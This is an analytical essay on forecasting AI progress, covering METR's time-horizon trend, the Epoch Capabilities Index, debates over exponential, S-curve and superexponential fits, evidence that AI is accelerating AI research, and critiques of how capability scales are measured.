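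The human times are noisy too. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates made without a timed success fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks. Correcting for this might shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

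Another correction has the opposite effect. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, many of whom would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

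The doubling time is much steadier because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by 50%, every model's horizon would also be 50% too long. On a logarithmic axis, that error would move all the points up by the same distance and leave the slope unchanged.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones changes the slope of the trend. If METR has overestimated how long the longest tasks take, recent models look better than they should and growth looks too fast. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which the public data cannot test. Their times would be shorter than a typical professional's, so METR would be underestimating how long those tasks take, and growth would look too slow.

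Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion when they estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour, so part of the steep rise in those years may come from measuring difficulty in human time. Projections from the latest models start well above 30 minutes, where the relationship was close to linear.

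### From 12 hours to a working year

If the trend continues, the time needed to go from a horizon of M to a horizon of T is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(T / M). A working year is about 2,000 hours, and a working month is a twelfth of that, or 167 hours. From a 12-hour horizon, a working month is 3.8 doublings away and a working year is 7.4. The table also includes projections from the 40-hour horizon, or one working week, reported in November 2026.

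| Starting point | Threshold | Doublings | Wait if doubling takes 7 months | Wait if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | Working month | 3.8 | 27 months (spring 2028) | 14 months (spring 2027) |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | Working year | 7.4 | 52 months (mid-2030) | 27 months (spring 2028) |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | Working month | 2.1 | 14 months (early 2028) | 7 months (mid-2027) |
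| 40 hours, November 2026 | Working year | 5.6 | 40 months (early 2030) | 20 months (mid-2028) |

Starting from 12 hours, the faster trend reaches a working year at about the same time as the slower trend reaches a working month. From February to November 2026, the slower trend would have raised the horizon from 12 hours to about 29 hours, and the faster trend would have raised it to about 68. The reported working week falls between these two figures, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

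Uncertainty about the starting point has a large effect on these dates. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, almost as many as it takes to get from 12 hours to a working month. A month-long horizon could therefore be nine to 35 months away with a seven-month doubling time, or five to 18 months away with a 3.6-month doubling time.

Requiring higher reliability also delays the forecast date. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, about seven doublings short of a working month. METR finds that the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. If that continues, raising the required success rate on month-long tasks from 50% to 80% delays the date by about as much as keeping it at 50% and requiring year-long tasks. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short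 tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

These projections also extend the scale far beyond the tasks METR had used to test Opus 4.6. No task in version 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, while a working month is more than five times that long and a working year is more than 60 times that long.

Cotra doubts that task length will remain a meaningful measure for tasks that long. An hour of bug fixing is nearly impossible to split among several people, because whoever does it needs to keep the whole problem in mind. But teams routinely divide a project that would take one person a year into pieces that take days or weeks. If AI agents could do the same, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size, and the year-long threshold would arrive sooner than the trend line implies. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully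 work, because people on a project benefit from understanding more than their own piece of it. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months.

### Comparing models that took different tests

The ECI uses the scores that models have already obtained on many separate benchmarks, so nobody needs to time people on the tasks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which models each score as

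score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula closely resembles METR's, and both belong to item response theory, a family of methods for estimating people's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same set of answers. METR uses the logarithm of human time as a task's difficulty, while the ECI has to estimate both difficulty and capability from the scores.

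This lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and an old model scores 50% on the easy one, which has a difficulty of 0. The old model's capability is then 0. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is about 2. It scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also about 2. The latest model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 88%, so its capability is about 4. The old and latest models can be placed on the same scale, about four units apart, because the middle model was tested on both benchmarks.

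The actual calculation fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the researchers set them using WinoGrande, an older benchmark.

The links are weakest at the top of the scale. When even the best models score close to zero on a new benchmark, their scores show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard it is. The paper suggests that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are therefore probably too high.

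A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on one that involves images. The published index uses a different scale from the paper's, and on it Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. Newer versions of both models have since taken the top two places overall, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

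On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had one of 2.65. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Since a unit means little on its own, the researchers compared their scores with METR's time horizons and found that a simple formula related the two fairly well:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

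For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, between METR's estimates of 138 minutes on the original tasks and 214 on version 1.1. A yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. (The paper's main text gives five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four.) The confidence interval for the yearly gain implies doubling times between about 3.4 and five months. That range includes the 3.6 months reported for METR's latest chart but not the original estimate of seven months.

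The paper extends its trend in a straight line to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and converts this to a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). These are probably weeks of 168 hours, not 40-hour working weeks, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, while 17 working weeks would be only 680 hours. If so, the paper's central projection is a horizon of about a working year or somewhat more by late 2028, a few months after the faster METR trend reaches the same point.

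The same projection implies a horizon of about 27 to 40 hours in November 2026, depending on whether one starts from GPT-5's score or works backwards from 4.4. The reported working week is at the top of that range. The agreement is encouraging for both measures, but it would be stronger confirmation if the methods were independent. The researchers used METR's horizons to work out how to convert their scores into hours.

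## Which curve should be drawn through the data?

METR and Epoch AI both project progress by extending a straight line, which for METR's time horizon means exponential growth. The same data could also fit an S-curve, on which growth slows as it nears a ceiling, or superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. These curves can be close together for every model released so far, yet reach a given capability level many years apart or never reach it.

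### Why early data cannot fix the shape

The most common S-curve, the logistic, has the formula

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the early growth rate, and t₀ is the date at which y reaches half of L. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one formula by the other gives the gap between them at any date:

S-curve / exponential = 1 − y/L

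The S-curve falls below its early exponential trend by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, and at 50% it is 50% below.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 10% shortfall means that models reach each new length about two and a half weeks late. The confidence intervals in METR's data are too wide for anyone to detect such a delay. At half the ceiling, the S-curve is a full doubling behind the exponential, which is easier to see, but by then the S-curve has less than one doubling left. Forecasters also have to estimate the early growth rate from the same noisy points, which makes a bend even harder to detect.

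Superexponential growth is just as hard to recognise early on. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + ... add up to 3.6 / 0.1, or 36 months, so the curve reaches infinity in three years. Yet after three doublings it is only about a month ahead of exponential growth with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months.

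The table starts from the 40-hour horizon reported in November 2026 and compares three cases in which the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Horizon reached | Doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 5.6 | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| About 20 working years | 10 | 23 months | 36 months | 57 months |
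| About 21,000 working years | 20 | 32 months | 72 months | 17 years |

If the threshold is a time horizon of one working year, the choice among these three curves moves the forecast date by less than a year, but it matters far more for forecasts of systems well beyond that threshold. An infinite time horizon would only mean that a model's success rate stays above 50% however long the task is.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

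Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark on which models have five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

Eight curves were compared on each measure. One was a straight line, one was a line that could change slope once, and one used separate lines for reasoning models and for all others. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the first came out in late 2024.) The other five bend upwards, ranging from a very gentle curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

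A flexible curve can always closely fit the data used to draw it, so Epoch AI scored the curves on prediction. It fitted each curve to only the early data, measured the curve's error in predicting later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. The researchers also prepared the data in four different ways, for example by counting only major releases, and checked whether dropping a single observation changed which curve scored best.

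Progress had clearly accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, the separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found that growth from 2024 was 90% faster on the ECI and 40% faster on METR's time horizon.

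WeirdML was the only measure that a single straight line fitted best. This may be because developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at work with so few attempts and no tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the three measures that accelerated come mostly from those fields. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

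Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate because, on any one measure, several upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the separate lines. The separate lines imply that progress continues at its new, faster rate, while the other curves imply that it keeps accelerating. The researchers also chose the candidates already knowing that reasoning models had changed the field, which gave the separate lines an advantage. None of the eight candidates was an S-curve, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than that it will not level off. The acceleration may also be partly an artefact of how the scores measure ability.

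### The case for a plateau

Two months earlier, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* had argued that a plateau fits METR's data as well as exponential growth does. The paper fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

The S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is biased towards the S-curve. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where missing by a factor of two counts equally for old and new models. The paper fitted its curve to the horizons themselves, so the few recent models with long horizons dominate, and then measured error on that same scale. It acknowledged that the two fits are not directly comparable. It also measured error on the same 15 models used to fit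 the curve, which does not test how well the curve predicts new ones.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date, and METR originally estimated it at about 2.3 hours, so the fitted ceiling must have been below five hours. In the same month the paper appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that this was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier.

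METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and the new set raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about seven and a half hours, which is still inside the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6. But the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November, a working week, is more than five times as long, so later models have exceeded this particular curve.

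The paper's other model has held up better. It treats a system's horizon as a product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base ability comes from the underlying language model, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would do so in June 2026, so growth should have slowed in the second half of 2026. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no such slowdown, although a new task set makes the comparison uncertain.

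The paper also proves that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points can keep growing rapidly until the last curve bends, and then levels off. On this view, a long exponential trend consists of many separate advances, each of which runs out. Extending the trend assumes that new advances will keep arriving on time. The paper concedes that they have done so for a decade, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible too.

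### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Because several curves fit the data, forecasters look for causes that could speed up or slow down the trend. The main argument for faster growth is that AI systems now help to develop their successors. If better models speed up research, the next models arrive sooner and speed it up further.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect inside a leading developer. Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to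 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public evidence concerns well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

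A single new model could also have produced part of the rise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the scores of Anthropic's public models are compatible with a one-off jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out a jump alone. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the old rate, also matches the data well.

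*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short LessWrong posts, offers an explanation for the late-2025 acceleration that does not involve AI doing research. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may have scaled up its reasoning training later. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not good enough then. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration. Its 80% figure applies to the pace a year later.

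Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that 80% for another reason. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, and a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more. In the model Tadepalli uses,

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45

Quadrupling labour alone speeds up progress about 2.1-fold, while quadrupling both labour and experiments speeds it up fourfold. After allowing for extra experiments, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. The source of the acceleration matters for forecasts because better models can increase AI's help at almost no extra cost, whereas more experiments require more chips.

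If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, divides progress into better software and more training computation. For the overall pace to double, software must improve three times as fast if it supplies half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two-thirds. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. She then assumes that labour and experiments contribute equally to software progress, so speeding up software by a given factor requires the square of that factor in labour, or four to nine times as much.

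Cotra rounds this up to about ten, because discoveries get harder as research advances. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The similar figures are somewhat reassuring, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and her calculation starts from METR's estimate. She concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

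### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's data on pretraining, published in November 2026, seem to show a much sharper acceleration. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reported the loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code.

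*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line covers less than a year, so a few models determine its slope.

AI-assisted research may have caused the change, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more ordinary cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its problems, OpenAI could apply the improvements it had accumulated and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. If this explanation is right, the steep fall comes from catching up and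 should ease when the backlog runs out.

Loss is also a poor guide to the overall pace because it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on three measures during that time. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two models from the same period, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but the capability score rose from 127 for GPT-4o to 149 for o3, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

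In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, while the ECI and a similar METR index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer output. A seven-fold change in the slope of the loss therefore doesn't mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast.

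Anthropic's loss curve appeared on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he says anyone using loss to set limits on AI development must remember, among other things, that it is independent of reinforcement learning.

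### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treated METR's assessment as the most important new evidence for its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that the assessment implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. They used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems than the best human researchers.

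| Method | What it extends | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of improvement in choosing worthwhile experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Growth in the extra research speed that comes with each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
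| Tom Davidson's toy model | Runaway progress from software improvements alone, if such progress is possible | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The dates for uplift per ECI point depend on whether the forecasters trust the staff's reports or assume that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier. Several of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

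The filtered model does include that feedback. The group's simulation produces many possible futures from different assumptions, and the forecasters kept only those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later, because the remaining futures had slower growth.

Lifland and colleagues admitted that their model had not predicted this. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given a chance of under 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November. The filter therefore keeps only a small, extreme share of the model's simulated futures, and the model's forecast may have been so far off because its structure was wrong. The forecasters looked for the cause but came to no firm conclusion.

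The six methods agree fairly closely, but much of their evidence comes from one company over one period. If Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI in reasoning training, or if extra experiments deserve half the credit, the 1.7 is too high and the filtered forecast moves later. Optimism among staff would distort both the labour forecast and one version of the ECI forecast.

All the forecasters nevertheless concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

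### What could slow growth down

Computing power cannot keep growing at its recent rate indefinitely. The low end of recent estimates is fourfold growth a year. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed in 2020, even that rate requires training budgets to triple annually. A budget of $1 billion for a training run would grow to about $250 billion in five years, close to the 1% of GDP at which her model capped spending. Electricity use would also rise unless chips became more efficient as quickly as computing power grew, and new power plants and transmission lines take years to build.

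Reinforcement learning may reach a limit sooner. It began as a small part of training, so developers could increase it tenfold without adding much to the total cost. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, another tenfold increase raises the total cost nearly tenfold. The acceleration that came with reasoning models might then fade even if reinforcement learning still works, and the time horizon could return to its older doubling time of about seven months.

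Data is also a constraint, because people do not write four times as much useful text each year. Developers can pay experts to write out the intermediate steps of proofs and programs, but experts' time is expensive and limited. They can also let models practise on problems with answers that a computer can check, but this makes up for the shortage more easily in mathematics and programming than in work that calls for judgement.

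These limits need not prevent rapid progress in 2027. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. The limits are stronger objections to projections that run several years ahead, including the slower METR trend, which doesn't reach a working year until about 2030.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case against runaway growth. He argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that improvements usually get harder to find as a field uses up its easier ideas. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over roughly 20 doublings,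 that is about 15% more researchers per doubling.

Chip density kept growing exponentially all the same, because the industry kept hiring. Whether harder problems slow progress depends on how quickly the research effort grows. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes k times as much work as the last, and the better AI that results multiplies the rate at which people and machines do that work by m. Then

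time for the next doubling = (k / m) × time for the last one

If m is 2 and k is 1.8, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the curve heads for infinity. If k is 2.2, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. If the horizon doubles along with software efficiency, 20 doublings from a 40-hour horizon take 32 months in the first case and 17 years in the second. A small error in m or k is enough to turn one case into the other.

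Cotra accepts that improvements get harder to find. Since Anthropic's human workforce grows at about its old rate, she reasons that AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at double its former speed. Progress would slow again if that contribution levelled off, which helps Thorstad's case.

Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it soon might. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have little basis for estimating k or m.

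## Do the scores show how much smarter a system has become?

Whether AI progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which matches METR's figure for models released since 2023. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line in ECI scores and an exponential curve in time horizons.

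Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither chart shows how much smarter AI has become. Showing that would require at least an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of extra capability anywhere on the scale, and Lewis holds that nobody has one for AI.

His argument concerns two links, one between a score and whatever the test measures, and another between that and what people care about. A higher maths score is evidence of a better mathematician even if both links are loose, but judging how much better requires both to be nearly exact. They are nearly exact in sprinting, because a time over 100 metres is very close to what people mean by how fast someone is. In football, a stopwatch still measures a player's running speed accurately, but the second link is loose because running twice as fast would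 not make anyone twice as good at football.

### Raw scores, contests and prediction loss

Equal increases in a benchmark score can represent very unequal gains in ability. Lewis compares benchmarks to funhouse mirrors, which stretch some parts of an image and squeeze others, and refers readers to an earlier argument by Lizka Vaintrob. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 200 problems, 30 of which can be solved with the same technique. A model that learns the technique gains 15 percentage points at once, which looks on a chart like a broad improvement in mathematics. The size of the jump depends on how many such problems the designer happened to include.

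The same gain in points can also matter more at one end of the scale than at the other. An autopilot that gives the right command 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. But a system that made a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts would already be transformative.

Elo ratings, best known from chess, get their units from contests. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result:

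P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system used in chess, a 100-point lead means an expected result of 64%, counting a draw as half a win. This holds for beginners and masters alike, so equal differences in rating have a fixed meaning. Researchers can rate AI models the same way, using people's votes between two answers or which model scores higher on each test.

Rating points measure the chance of winning, which depends on the contest as well as the contestants. In one of Lewis's examples, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will hire Alice nearly every time, which puts her rating far above Bob's. If the employer notices only differences of 50%, the choice will be almost random and the two ratings will be close. In chess, winning is most of what people mean by being good, but few people would call the best engines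 infinitely better than human players, even though never losing to a person implies an infinite rating gap.

Prediction loss has a natural unit too, because it reflects how much probability a model gave to the text that came next. Lewis likens it to reaction time, which psychologists measure in milliseconds and which correlates weakly with intelligence. Reacting twice as fast doesn't make a person twice as smart, and Lewis argues that a model whose predictions come twice as close need not be twice as capable.

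### Where the ECI gets its units

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and warns that its absolute values mean nothing by themselves. The current scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 as reference points, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. But Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150.

Those intervals come from the S-shaped formula that relates capability to scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. A different formula would give different units. Lewis notes that the paper behind the index also tested a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%. The line fitted the data as well as the S-curve did, but on it the first gain is about one and a half times the second.

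Lewis concedes that this choice makes little difference overall. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so most sensible formulas would produce a similar chart. He is more doubtful of the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. The share of correct answers would have to rise with ability in the same pattern for chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks. Without that assumption, statisticians could still rank the models, but they couldn't determine the distances between them from the data.

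Education researchers face a similar problem when they join tests for different school years into one scale. Children's progress appears to speed up or slow down with age, depending on the method. These researchers also have far more data to work with. A test for people may draw on hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

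Different measures give very different sizes for the same advance. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The paper behind the ECI estimated that the second step was possibly twice as large as the first. Lewis estimated that it was about 30 times as large in minutes of time horizon. Limited data on GPT-3 may explain part of the difference, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* urges caution about any ECI estimate from before 2023. But even with better data the two ratios would not match, because index points and minutes are different units.

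### One release in minutes and in doublings

Time horizons seem to be the best candidate for a scale of capability because they have a true zero and a unit everybody understands. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, a gain of 426. (METR estimated 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in January 2026, before fixing a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons.) If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would have added almost one and a half times as much capability as all earlier AI progress combined.

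The same release looks much less dramatic when measured in doublings. Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes is 2.45 times Opus 4.5's 293 minutes, or 1.3 doublings. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives the horizon of GPT-2, a model from 2019, as two seconds. Opus 4.5's horizon was about 8,800 times as long, or 13 doublings, so Opus 4.6 added a tenth to the progress since GPT-2. This comparison mixes two versions of METR's task set, because METR never re-measured GPT-2 on the newer one.

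Both horizon estimates are uncertain. The low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is only 25 minutes above the central estimate for Opus 4.5. A few tasks also strongly influenced the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass. Opus 4.6 did better on five, and on two it went from no successes to 83% and 100%. Lewis calculates that Opus 4.6 added only 40% as much to the horizon at 80% reliability as all earlier progress combined.

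More precise measurements would not remove the oddity, because the latest doubling on any exponential curve adds as much as everything before it. If capability is measured in minutes, AI makes as much progress every few months as in its whole previous history.

Lewis suggests a reason why horizons might grow exponentially even if ability grew steadily. Harder tasks take people disproportionately longer, and a more skilled person finishes in a fraction of the time, instead of a fixed number of minutes sooner. Roughly,

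human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − human ability)

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by ten. If a model could handle one more unit each year, it would improve at a constant rate on the difficulty scale, but its time horizon would grow tenfold a year.

Research on human test-takers supports the formula, since their response times tend to vary by ratios in this way. The formula also fits METR's experience that its own engineers finished tasks taken from its code about ten times as fast as the professionals it hired. Lewis also finds that a model's horizon closely follows the share of METR's tasks it passes, and that each extra six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

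One could reply that time is the right measure of ability, so ability really does grow exponentially. By that measure, a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics improves by many orders of magnitude. A system could also be 1,000 times better than an average physicist and still be nowhere near able to discover general relativity in 1915. The data fit this reading as well as they fit Lewis's.

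A reader of Lewis's post points out that there is some choice even in how to scale temperature. Kelvin is a ratio scale, but equal steps in kelvin are not equally difficult, since cooling something by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Physicists still have a theory of temperature, which explains why mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree slightly, whereas there is no comparable theory of AI capability.

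### Did newer tests create the 2024 acceleration?

Benchmark designers look for questions that distinguish between current models, so the tests change as the models do. A change in how fast scores rise may therefore come partly from the tests. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up from April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizon from October 2024, and it described the two results as consistent. Lewis suggests that both measures may be distorted in the same way.

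A test separates models sharply if a small gain in ability changes the score a lot. Tests made up of tasks with many steps tend to do this. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. If it improves to 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time, a gain of 24 points. On a single-step task, the same improvement raises the score by only five points.

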